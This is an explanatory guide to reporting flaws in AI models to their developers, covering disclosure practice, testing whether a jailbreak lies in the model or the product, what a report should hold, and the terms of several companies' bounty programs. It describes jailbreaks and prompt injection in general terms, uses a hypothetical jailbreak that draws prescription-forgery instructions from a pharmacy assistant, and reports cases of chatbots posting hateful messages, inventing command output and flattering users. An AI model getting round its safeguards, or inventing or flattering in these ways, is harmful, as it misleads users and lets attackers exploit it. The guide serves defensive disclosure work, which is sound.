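# Reporting flaws in AI models to their developers: bounties, disclosure channels and legal protection for testers

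## Who finds flaws in AI models and who can fix them

AI flaw reporting means telling a company about a fault in its AI model so that the company can fix it. Reports usually come from outside the company: from academic researchers, security testers, ordinary users, and firms that build products on the model. These reporters borrow most of their procedures from software security, where people who find flaws and vendors have followed a common routine for decades. The routine is harder to apply to AI, partly because models behave differently from ordinary programs and partly because the company whose name is on a product often did not train the model inside it.

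Outsiders are needed to find flaws in general-purpose models because no company can foresee every use. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) survey twelve reporting systems and propose a design for a shared one. They point out that developers and deployers cannot find all the critical flaws themselves, particularly when people use a system in settings nobody considered during its development.

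### From the developer to the user

An imaginary pharmacy chain rents a model that another company trained and uses it to run a chat assistant on its website.

The model developer trained that model and holds its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. It can retrain the model, replace it with a new version, or add a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. But it has a limited view of the pharmacy's customers. If the pharmacy connects directly to the developer's servers, the conversations pass through them, though privacy terms may limit who reads them and how long the developer keeps them. The developer does not see what customers do with the answers.

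A cloud host, a company that rents out computing power and offers models from several developers, may also stand between the developer and the client. The host runs the machines and knows which client is using which model. It can suspend an account, withdraw a model version or add its own filter, but it cannot normally retrain another company's closed model. Conversations run through the host's servers, and how much of them reaches the developer depends on the contracts.

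The pharmacy is the deployer. It chooses the model, writes the standing instructions sent with every customer's message, connects the assistant to its stock list and prescription records, and can read its own chat logs, but it cannot access the model's weights. The customer sees the least, only an answer on a screen under the pharmacy's logo. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) observe in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that even people who use a developer's own service often cannot tell which version of the model they are using.

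That ignorance is a practical problem. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (through the developer's website, its programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location, since laws differ. Of these, a customer of the pharmacy could supply only the location. Most reporting forms ask for the model's name and leave the other details to free text, if they ask for them at all.

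Open-weight models are an exception. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, so the host or the pharmacy can retrain the model without the developer's help. However, the developer cannot recall copies already in use.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

"Flaw" is the broadest of the standard terms. Longpre and colleagues use it for any condition or behavior of an AI system that allows a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives shorter and vaguer warnings about side effects to customers who write in Spanish. The assistant has a flaw even though nobody has attacked it and perhaps nobody has come to harm.

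A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. For example, the assistant has a vulnerability if someone can obtain another customer's prescriptions by hiding instructions in a document it reads. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to harm, with or without an attacker. If the assistant confuses two medicines with similar names, that is a hazard even if no customer has yet acted on the mistake. An incident is an event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy breach, such as a customer taking the wrong medicine and falling ill. The choice between "hazard" and "vulnerability" depends mostly on profession. Longpre and colleagues define the two identically and note that safety engineers prefer "hazard" and security specialists prefer "vulnerability". Their form sorts reports by whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw.

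A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and it is often the developer who can fix it. A narrow jailbreak gets the model to answer one forbidden question or a few closely related ones, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests to the same model. Either kind may also work on other developers' models, in which case it is called transferable. Longpre and colleagues, however, use "universal" for flaws that affect many systems at once, so a report should say whether it means many kinds of request or many systems.

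A jailbreak that works on only one model can still affect many companies. If a pharmacy's assistant is vulnerable because of its underlying model, a bank and a tutoring service that rent the same model may be vulnerable too.

### Where a fix can go

The pharmacy, the host and the developer can each act against a jailbreak, with very different reach.

| Place of the fix | What changes | Who controls it | Who benefits |
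|---|---|---|---|
| Product prompt | The standing instructions sent with each message | The deployer | Users of that product |
| Filter | Rules that block certain words, topics or files | The deployer or the host | Users of that product, or of the host's service |
| Safety classifier | The AI system that checks requests or answers | Usually the developer; a host or deployer can add its own | Users of every product behind it |
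| Retraining | The model's weights | The developer; for open-weight models, anyone with a copy | Users of every product that adopts the new version |

A deployer can therefore fix a flaw in its own product without fixing it for anyone else. If the pharmacy stops the jailbreak by adding a line to its product prompt, the bank's assistant is no safer, and the developer may never hear about the flaw.

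Whether an output counts as a flaw also depends on the layer. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a language model that can produce hate speech, inside a system with a detector that blocks it. The model's developer may document this tendency as a known limitation. But if a company presents the whole system as free of hate speech, any that reaches a user is a flaw in the system. A reporter therefore needs to know whether the developer or the company promised that hate speech would not appear.

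### How software disclosure works

Software security has an established procedure for flaws that one party finds and another must fix. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes it as gathering information from finders, coordinating who receives that information, and then disclosing the vulnerability and its remedies to the public and others. The guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated vulnerability disclosure since 1988.

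The center began as the Computer Emergency Response Team, which the US military research agency DARPA (1988) announced in December of that year, shortly after a self-replicating program had invaded many defense and research computers. Besides responding to attacks, the team was to be a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. DARPA reasoned that computers and networks had become too varied for any single organization to keep all the necessary expertise in house.

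A case starts when the finder privately reports a flaw to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which passes the report to the companies concerned. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners. The guide advises vendors to keep these reports away from ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. The vendor should then acknowledge the report within a set time, such as two to three business days, check that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is.

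Meanwhile the finder keeps quiet, and the length of this embargo is the most contested part of the procedure. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has a patch. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair requires changing a technical standard. CERT/CC considers 45 days demanding enough for a large organization and sees no benefit in a shorter limit. It also rejects keeping every flaw secret until a fix exists, because finders who see no responsible way to publish often feel that they must publish on their own to make the vendor act. CISA and its partners set no time limit, but they warn that attackers may discover the same flaw during a long embargo, and that a leak becomes more likely with each additional party who knows about the flaw.

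AI has made that worry more serious for ordinary software. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Lang, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quotes another participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, who argued that a vulnerability found with a language model should be treated as already public, because anyone who asks a similar question will get a similar result. If he is right, an embargo on such a finding protects very little.

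During the embargo the vendor develops a fix and, in good practice, lets the finder test it. Other companies may have built the faulty component into their own products. CERT/CC helps notify these downstream vendors and, where possible, gets the patch to them privately before publication. If the original vendor does not answer, CERT/CC still tries to alert the downstream vendors. Software disclosure already provides for companies in the pharmacy's position.

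The last step for the finder and the vendor is to publish an advisory that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy, usually with a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalog of known vulnerabilities. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* assigns the remaining task, installing the patch, to the deployer.

A vulnerability disclosure program sets out what outsiders may test, where to send findings and what to expect in return. A bug bounty also pays for reports that meet its rules. A US directive requires federal agencies to have a disclosure policy but lets them choose whether to offer bounties (CISA, 2024). Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies with substantial AI products and found no disclosure channel at 96 of them, or 36%.

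### Why models fit the practice imperfectly

Some model flaws can be handled through this routine without trouble. Cattell and colleagues cite researchers who got ChatGPT to reproduce parts of its training data, told OpenAI privately, waited the customary 90 days and then published. Other cases are harder, first because it can be unclear whether a flaw exists.

A tester who crashes a program with a malformed file can usually crash it again, but a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth, so a single transcript proves little about how often the failure occurs. Not every failure is worth reporting, because people expect machine-learning systems to make mistakes, as Cattell and colleagues point out. In their example of a spam filter, a report of one missed email is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed emails may call for no more than fresh training data. But the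 vendor needs to know if there is an easy way to get messages past the filter. Some outputs are so serious that a developer cannot accept them even once. Deciding where a failure falls between these extremes takes judgment and often statistics.

Flaws in AI models are also harder to fix. Software vulnerabilities typically have clear remedies, whereas a model flaw may require retraining, a different design or a narrower statement of what the model is for. Stricter safeguards also affect people who mean no harm. A safety classifier that blocks all questions about dangerous doses removes one method of jailbreaking, but it also prevents a parent from asking a pharmacy's AI assistant how much painkiller is too much for a child.

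The finder may not be able to confirm that the developer fixed the flaw. Many developers run their models on their own servers and can change them for everybody at once, without announcing a new version. After such a change, the old behavior can no longer be reproduced. Central updates also weaken one of the main reasons for publishing software flaws, which is that deployers must learn of a patch to install it. Publication still helps customers judge what they are buying and lets other developers check their own models.

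Other developers may well need to fix the same flaw. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's CERT division said in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that a person who reports a problem in one model is not checking whether other vendors and integrators share the weakness. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors. Piao and colleagues describe an older case in which researchers found that several commercial language systems were vulnerable to the same imperceptible manipulation of text. The researchers reported it but received little response, and most of the providers did not fix it at the time.

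Finally, many of the harms are not security breaches. The CVE program defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that damages confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, the secrecy of information, its soundness, or access to the system). Vague warnings for Spanish-speaking customers damage none of these. Company policies also focus on security. Only 48 of the 264 companies that Piao and colleagues studied mentioned AI flaws in their disclosure policies. These policies covered breaches of conventional security goals in 91% of cases, harmful output in 45%, jailbreaks in 27% and false statements by the model ("hallucinations") in 17%. Yet most of the public AI incidents that the researchers linked to these companies concerned content safety. The flaws most likely to trouble the public are therefore among the hardest to report under existing rules.

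### The argument for a wider term

Security researchers at first asked whether the existing system for tracking software vulnerabilities could also cover flaws in AI models. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021), several of them at CERT/CC, ran a thought experiment on what would change if machine-learning flaws received CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for software vulnerabilities. By 2024, Cattell and colleagues had counted only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems, one for an email filter that attackers could copy and one for a language-model exploit that let attackers run code. When researchers found a way around Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC published a note about the flaw, but it received no CVE number.

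Cattell and colleagues concluded that the field needed a new term, "flaw", and a process to go with it. They define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the "defined intent and scope" of a model's design. Intent means what the developer says the model is for and how well it should perform. Scope means the model's limits, including known faults the developer doesn't plan to fix. Both belong in the model card, the document developers publish to describe a model. Bias can then be reported just as a security hole can, if the developer has claimed the model is free of it.

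Cattell and colleagues propose coordinated flaw disclosure, in which the reporter submits sample inputs together with the outputs that the model should not have produced. The developer decides whether the samples contradict the model card, and may object that the sample is skewed or ask for more data. A reporter who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel, which may inspect confidential data that the developer will not show the reporter. Cattell and colleagues consider this panel essential because the developer is sometimes the only party able to verify a flaw, and should not also have the final decision on it. Accepted samples go into automatic tests that the developer repeats on later versions, since a flaw can come back. The researchers planned a trial with real reports and a panel for the DEF CON 32 hacker conference in August 2024.

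The model card is the weak point because developers write their own, with no common standard, and a card with few claims gives testers few violations to report. Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive card for Meta's Llama 2 with the sparse one for a model from the French company Mistral, which intended the model as a base for other systems. They propose a "common use" clause, under which failures at a task become reportable once enough people use the model for it, whatever the card says. If enough people ask a general chatbot about medicines, for example, its developer would have to accept reports about bad medical answers.

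Longpre, Ghosh and colleagues rely even less on the card to define a flaw. They count breaches of implied policies as well as stated ones, so a user can report a dangerous answer that no document had ruled out. This makes the test less definite, because a developer can check a report against its own card but can dispute at length what its policies imply.

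## Tracing a flaw to the model or the product, and writing the report

Suppose a customer phrases a question in a way that gets the pharmacy's AI assistant to explain how to forge a prescription, and an employee notices the exchange in the chat log. Before writing to the developer, the pharmacy should find out whether the flaw is in the model or in something the pharmacy added, which it can probably fix the same day. An outside researcher sees only the website, and so has less evidence for telling where the flaw is.

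### Repeating the failure

Before looking for a cause, the tester has to find out how often the failure happens, because a single refusal or failure is poor evidence about any model that chooses its words partly by chance. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, while varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of words is). An AI model marked each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not get the same mark every time. Even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove chance, 5% to 12% varied. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent marking. The models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the requests did not use jailbreaks, so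 a deployer should not expect the same percentages.

The tester also needs a rule for what counts as a failure. One of Larsen's requests got 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers. The failure rate is 40% if only full answers count as failures and 85% if partial answers do too. Either rule is defensible if the tester chooses it beforehand and applies it throughout. It helps if the person marking the answers doesn't know which system wrote them. In Larsen's study, two AI judges with the same instructions disagreed. One gave varying marks on 32% of the requests to Llama 3.1 8B, and the other did so on 27%.

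Each trial should use the same settings and type of account, and should start in a new conversation because earlier messages affect later answers. A few other wordings are also worth trying, because a hundred runs of one prompt show only what that wording produces.

### Four places to run the test

The tester runs the same trials on the product, on the bare model, on another product that uses the same model, and on another developer's model.

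The bare model here means the model without the pharmacy's standing instructions, documents, tools and filters. Anyone with a developer account can usually send it messages through its programming interface. It is seldom completely bare, because the developer's own safety classifiers may still be running and a cloud host may add a filter, such as Microsoft's, which sorts harmful content into four levels of severity. The test should therefore use the same access route as the product, with the same model version, temperature and reasoning mode. The pharmacy can look up these details, but a researcher may have to ask for them.

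The comparison that matters most is between the product and the bare model. All the numbers below are hypothetical.

| System and result | Failure rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy's assistant, 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| Bare model, first scenario, 13 of 20 | 65% | 43% to 82% |
| Bare model, second scenario, 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| Pharmacy's assistant, longer test, 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |

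The Wilson interval is a standard estimate of the range in which the true failure rate plausibly lies, and it works tolerably well for small samples. For an observed rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.7 and n = 20, this comes to 0.668 ± 0.187, or about 48% to 85%. Five times as many trials cut the width of the range roughly in half.

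In the first scenario, the bare model fails about as often as the product, so the weakness is probably in the model. But the pharmacy's instructions could still be making it noticeably worse. With only 20 trials on each side, the 95% interval for the difference in failure rates runs from about 23 percentage points lower on the product to 32 points higher. The second scenario is much clearer because the intervals for the two failure rates do not overlap, and the pharmacy should look for the cause in its own product.

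These intervals account only for chance. If the developer changes the model on Tuesday night, a product test from Tuesday can't be compared with a bare-model test from Wednesday. Alternating between the two tests within the same hour mostly avoids this problem.

The comparison is worth repeating after a repair. If the pharmacy adds a line to its instructions and its product's failures drop to 1 in 20, but the bare model still fails 13 times, the model's developer needs the report as much as before.

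The tester can also test the tutoring service, which rents the same model, if the service's owner permits it. Frequent failures there would make the pharmacy's instructions an unlikely cause of the flaw. Refusals would be weaker evidence, because the service may have its own filter and because even 0 failures in 20 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16%.

If another developer's model fails the same test, that suggests a transferable flaw, which both developers need to hear about. It could also mean that neither developer forbids the answer and the tester's rule for what counts as a failure is too strict.

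### Finding the part responsible

When the evidence points to the product, the deployer can remove one component at a time and rerun the trials, a method called ablation. xAI did this in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok had posted hateful messages on X. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI traced the behavior to a few of Grok's instructions, which were not to fear offending people, to match the tone of a post, and to reply like a human. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a code update had brought back these outdated instructions, and they were live for 16 hours.

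The cause was in the product, but the model may have contributed. xAI says the lines led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging. Another deployer could innocently write a similar instruction, so a developer has reason to want such a case reported even when deleting a line fixes it.

Tracing can be slow even for a company that owns every layer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a month of complaints in the spring of 2026 that its Claude models had become worse. The complaints were about quality, not safety, but tracing them took the same kind of work. Anthropic found three separate changes to its products: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. People who used the models through the programming interface were unaffected. Because the changes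 reached different users on different dates, the complaints initially looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug from its engineers, who took over a week to find it. They detected the effect of the short-answer instruction by removing lines from the product's instructions and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance.

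A pharmacy without access to the developer's logs will probably have less success tracing a flaw, but it can often tell whether the flaw is in the model or the product without discovering the mechanism.

A failure on the bare model can also come from the infrastructure that runs it rather than from the weights. In August and September 2025, users noticed that Claude's answers had become erratic. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the causes were three bugs in the infrastructure, which serves Claude on three hardware platforms. A tester who reported those failures to Anthropic would have reached the right company, but retraining the model would not have fixed the bugs.

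### What the report should contain

In the first scenario, the pharmacy's report to the developer might look like this.

| Item | The pharmacy's entry (hypothetical) |
|---|---|
| Model, version, mode | Full model name and version from the account settings; extended reasoning off |
| Access route | A cloud host's programming interface |
| Location | Ireland |
| Time and identifiers | December 3, 14:10 to 15:05 UTC; request IDs for all 40 trials |
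| Steps | Exact messages in order, with the pharmacy's standing instructions attached |
| Expected and actual behavior | Should refuse; explains how to forge a prescription |
| Success rate | 14 of 20 on the product, 13 of 20 on the bare model; partial answers not counted |
| Harm | Could help someone obtain controlled medicines; no known case |
| Other systems | One other developer's model, 0 of 20; no other product tested |
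| Disclosure | Not public; also sent to the cloud host |

Much of this follows from what nine people at seven AI developers told Longpre and colleagues about the reports they receive. The model's name isn't enough, because one name can cover several versions and modes. In the Claude Code case, the same model behaved differently after its default reasoning level changed, and a complaint with a date and version number was far easier to match to one of the three changes. Microsoft asks for the version numbers on which the researcher confirmed the finding. A reporter who can't find out the version should write "unknown", since a wrong guess may send the developer to the wrong system.

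The access route determines which safeguards and which company's servers were involved. It may also be a playground, a web page where customers try out a model. Developers also want a way to find the exact session in their logs. Anthropic attaches a unique request ID to every response from its programming interface. Customers who use its platform through AWS, Amazon's cloud service, receive two IDs, one for AWS support and one for Anthropic's, so it is safest to keep both. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* asks for a conversation ID, which the user can get by typing a short command in the chat.

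Among the laws that make the reporter's location matter, developers mentioned the European Union's Digital Services Act.

Testers should list the steps the developer's staff need to reproduce the failure, including any earlier messages and uploaded files, and describe what the system should have done instead. If the complaint is that Spanish-speaking customers get vaguer warnings, for example, somebody has to say what an adequate warning would be. Describing the expected behavior may seem unnecessary when the answer is about forging prescriptions. Microsoft asked for the expected behavior in the terms of a hacking event in early 2026.

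The report should give the number of successes and trials, because the developer can't compare "often" with its own results after a fix. The number of trials can also affect whether a report qualifies for a reward. For one type of attack on its AI agents, OpenAI (2026) requires that the behavior be reproducible at least 50% of the time. A result of 14 in 20 leaves a little doubt about whether the behavior meets that requirement, because the confidence interval starts at 48%, but 70 in 100 would remove that doubt.

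The reporter should describe who could be hurt and how, and separate harm that has happened from harm that might. Academics consulted by Longpre and colleagues pointed out that some flaws look minor in one conversation but serious across a whole population. A chatbot that flatters its users is an example. A reporter who sees only one conversation can at least mention how many people use the product.

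A list of other affected systems shows developers whether a flaw is limited to one careless deployer or affects all their customers. The list should also include the systems that passed and those that nobody tested.

Finally, the developer needs to know whether the flaw is already public or soon will be, because a jailbreak circulating on social media must be investigated quickly. Recipients called this information critical for setting priorities, but Longpre and colleagues found that only the CERT/CC and Google forms asked for it. On any other form, the reporter should volunteer it, along with the names of any other companies or agencies that have the report.

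A report does not have to explain what caused the flaw. Outsiders often cannot tell whether training data, a classifier or a hidden instruction produced an answer. Including a guess does no harm if the reporter labels it as a guess.

### Dangerous, private and illegal material

A report that a model explained how to forge prescriptions does not need to include the full instructions. The reporter can quote a harmless opening line, describe the rest in general terms and replace the key details with a note that they have been left out. With the request ID, the developer can look up the full answer in its own records, provided it has kept them. The developer may be unable to reproduce the failure without the prompt, so the prompt belongs in the private report sent through the developer's designated channel, but not in a public post or a general support ticket.

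The pharmacy's staff should also replace customer data, since the original log may contain a real person's name and prescriptions. They can rerun the test from a test account with an invented customer, check that the failure still occurs, and report that run. They should also take the request ID from the test session, since the original ID could lead the developer's staff to the customer's conversation. Microsoft tells researchers in its bounty programs to set up test accounts and, where possible, to include a set label in the account name that marks it as used for security research.

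Child sexual abuse material, real or AI-generated, needs different handling. Longpre and colleagues warn that even possessing it or submitting it as evidence may be illegal. Nobody should try to produce it to test a model, including through the repeated trials described above. Anyone who comes across it by accident should stop testing and should not save it, screenshot it or attach it to a report.

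A finder should report child sexual abuse material to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain, and follow that body's instructions before sending anything. Child-safety organizations advised Longpre and colleagues that evidence should go only to such authorities, while a separate, sanitized report could name the model and flag the risk. Some experts would not allow even a free-text description, since a detailed one might count as distributing illegal content. The reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built asks about such material in its first step and, as MIT explains, directs the reporter to the authorities instead of accepting it.

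Few of the forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed offered guidance on this point. Google's bounty program at least sends researchers to a separate form for illegal content. If a form gives no instructions, reporters should not assume they may attach the evidence.

### Why reports fail

People reporting a flaw are most often tempted to send only a screenshot. A screenshot can leave out earlier messages, personal settings and the model's version, and the developer's staff must retype the prompt to test it. They also cannot tell whether the answer appeared once in two attempts or once in two hundred. Anthropic said that feedback sent from within the product and specific, reproducible examples posted by users enabled it to find and fix the Claude Code problems.

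If an otherwise complete report omits the model version and the current model refuses the prompt, the developer's staff can't tell whether an update removed the flaw or it never existed. Microsoft pays for Copilot flaws only if they are reproducible on the latest version. For the most serious kinds of flaw, it pays $30,000 if the report is complete and $3,000 if it isn't. According to Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*, new completeness requirements apply to reports sent from October 20, 2026.

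A well-documented report may still describe a harmless answer. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that yield only rude language or information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. Before reporting, a tester can run a few ordinary searches to see how much the model added. A chatbot may also invent the output of a command it never ran on the company's server, and Microsoft lists reports of such output among those that typically earn no reward. To show that a command ran, the tester needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a changed file in the tester's own account. For dangerous instructions, the equivalent check is to ask someone qualified in the subject, not to try following them.

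A sound report can also go to the wrong company. In the second scenario, the developer's staff would try the pharmacy's prompt on the bare model, see it refuse 19 times out of 20 and reasonably close the case, while the faulty instruction stayed in the pharmacy's product. Researchers also make the opposite mistake and report a model's flaw to the deployer. Microsoft tells researchers in its Copilot terms to report vulnerabilities in an OpenAI model to OpenAI, which requires them to know where the vulnerability is. A researcher who cannot test the bare model should say so and send the report to the deployer, which can run the comparison and pass the result to the developer.

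## Choosing a developer's channel: bounties, forms and their terms

Large AI developers run several reporting channels, each with its own scope, pay and secrecy rules. Most exclude jailbreaks from their main bug bounties and send the finder to another channel, if they have one. OpenAI or Anthropic could reject a pharmacy's excellent report about a forged-prescription jailbreak because the pharmacy sent it to the wrong program.

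The table below compares the main channels. OpenAI and Anthropic publish many of their own terms. The entries for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) come from *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers before release. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers and were unhappy with the result, so their account is partly a complaint. The Huawei entry and part of the Microsoft entry reflect policies from 2025 that Piao, Li and Woods (2025), of the University of Edinburgh, collected for *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, the revised version of their study of 264 companies. A dash means that these sources don't settle the point. Companies often change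 their terms, so a finder should check the current ones before sending anything.

| Channel | Jailbreaks accepted? | Payment | Confidentiality | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | No | Up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | OpenAI publishes confirmed vulnerabilities and credits finders who ask | – |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | No, with case-by-case exceptions for other harmful flaws | Up to $7,500 | – | – |
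| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal ones, from accepted applicants | $50,000 | Agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages | – |
| Anthropic public bounty | No | Yes, for security flaws | Finder waits for Anthropic's written confirmation | Acknowledgment in three business days |
| Anthropic jailbreak mailbox | Yes | None mentioned | – | – |
| Anthropic weapons-related bounty | Universal ones, by invitation | Up to $25,000 in the spring 2025 round | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix | Timely feedback, no set period |
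| Anthropic cyber jailbreak program | Yes, for hacking help from Claude Fable 5 | None | Finder may publish after agreeing on the timing | – |
| Google | No; feedback buttons in its products | None for jailbreaks | – | None |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty | AI security flaws yes; jailbreaks alone unclear | $30,000 for the most serious flaws, if the report is complete | – | – |
| Meta | No | None for jailbreaks | – | – |
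| SpaceXAI | Not in the bounty; a separate mailbox takes model issues | – | – | – |
| Huawei | Policy did not mention AI in 2025 | – | – | – |

### How OpenAI divides its reports

OpenAI has handled reports about model behavior separately from reports about software security since it opened its first bounty in 2023. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company asked researchers to submit model safety issues through a separate form because these were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The security bounty covers conventional vulnerabilities, such as a flaw that gives one customer access to another's data.

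It also has the highest rewards, which OpenAI raised in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. A critical vulnerability in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex or the programming interface can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for well-documented reports and regular contributors can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI applied the new ranges to pending reports and promised to make up the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days.

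The $172,000 figure overstates the change in the top payment. The highest base payment did not rise, since the journalist Tom Quinn had already given $100,000 as the maximum when he reported on OpenAI's safety program. The largest gains went to people who find more ordinary vulnerabilities. The increase applies to security flaws, so people who find jailbreaks gained nothing.

OpenAI opened the Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for abuse that could cause real harm without meeting the definition of a security vulnerability. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programs for others, hosts it, as Woollacott notes in *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*. Much of its scope concerns agents, which browse the web or carry out tasks for a user. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including how its models reason, and ways to bypass account controls,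 such as evading a ban. Staff from the safety and security bounties sort the reports together and can move a report to the other program, so a finder who picks the wrong one of the two loses little.

For agents, the program mainly targets prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where another person's agent will read it, such as on a web page. The text makes the agent leak that person's information or do something harmful. The attack must be reproducible at least half the time. The program covers OpenAI's own agents, which don't include the pharmacy's assistant.

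A prompt injection has a victim other than the person typing, while a jailbreak is normally something a user does in their own conversation. OpenAI excludes general jailbreaks from the program. It will consider flaws outside its listed categories case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition makes the 2023 objection an entry requirement. The pharmacy's staff could easily describe the harm, but they would struggle to name the fix without access to the model.

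Jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon go to a private program. In April 2026 OpenAI invited vetted specialists to test its model GPT-5.5 and took applications from others. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required testers to find a single prompt that, in a fresh chat, got the model to answer all five biosafety questions without triggering moderation. The first to succeed would receive $25,000, and OpenAI could pay smaller sums for partial success.

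In July OpenAI (2026) turned the campaign into a standing program with rolling applications, starting with GPT-5.6 and continuing with later frontier models. It also doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a nondisclosure agreement. The program still doesn't accept jailbreaks on other subjects, however serious.

### Anthropic's confidential and open programs

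Anthropic's public bounty, on the platform HackerOne, covers its infrastructure and code. The May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but Anthropic asks people who find such problems to write to a separate mailbox, modelbugbounty, with enough detail for its staff to replicate them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from February 2025, lists another mailbox, usersafety, for the same purpose, but the address in the newer policy is the better choice.

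Under both policies, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days. Neither makes clear whether that promise covers a jailbreak sent to the mailbox. Under the bounty's rules, Anthropic may close theoretical reports written by AI, and finders, including those who used AI, must validate each vulnerability and supply a working demonstration.

Anthropic runs an invitation-only bounty for universal jailbreaks on topics related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It took applications for an early round in the summer of 2024. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a later round, in which participants attacked an unreleased version of the company's safety classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and could earn up to $25,000. That round closed on May 18, 2025, and four days later Anthropic moved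 the participants to a successor program on Claude Opus 4, which also took new applications. Testing safeguards before release lets a developer fix weaknesses before any customer depends on them, which an ordinary reporting form cannot do.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the price of admission. Participants may not disclose jailbreaks outside the program without Anthropic's express consent, "even resolved ones".

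Anthropic chose nearly opposite terms for jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. In July 2026, it opened a HackerOne program for such jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, as it restored access to the model after a suspension by the US government. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a finding without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

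Anthropic also published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block, which helps a researcher judge whether a finding is worth reporting. The list includes requests for malware, ransomware and the sabotage of physical systems such as power supplies. For now it also includes much of what professional security testers do, such as writing working exploits, because Anthropic has no good way to tell those testers from criminals. Anthropic considers it low risk to search for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can also find. The classifiers block some of these searches as a precaution, so getting one through is a minor finding.

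Anthropic lists cheating in games, automated CAPTCHA solving and scams that involve no malware as outside these classifiers. It also doesn't try to stop people from extracting Claude's standing instructions, which it publishes. The pharmacy's jailbreak is about prescriptions, so it would not qualify for the cyber program or the weapons bounty. If the pharmacy's assistant runs on Claude, the report should go to the mailbox.

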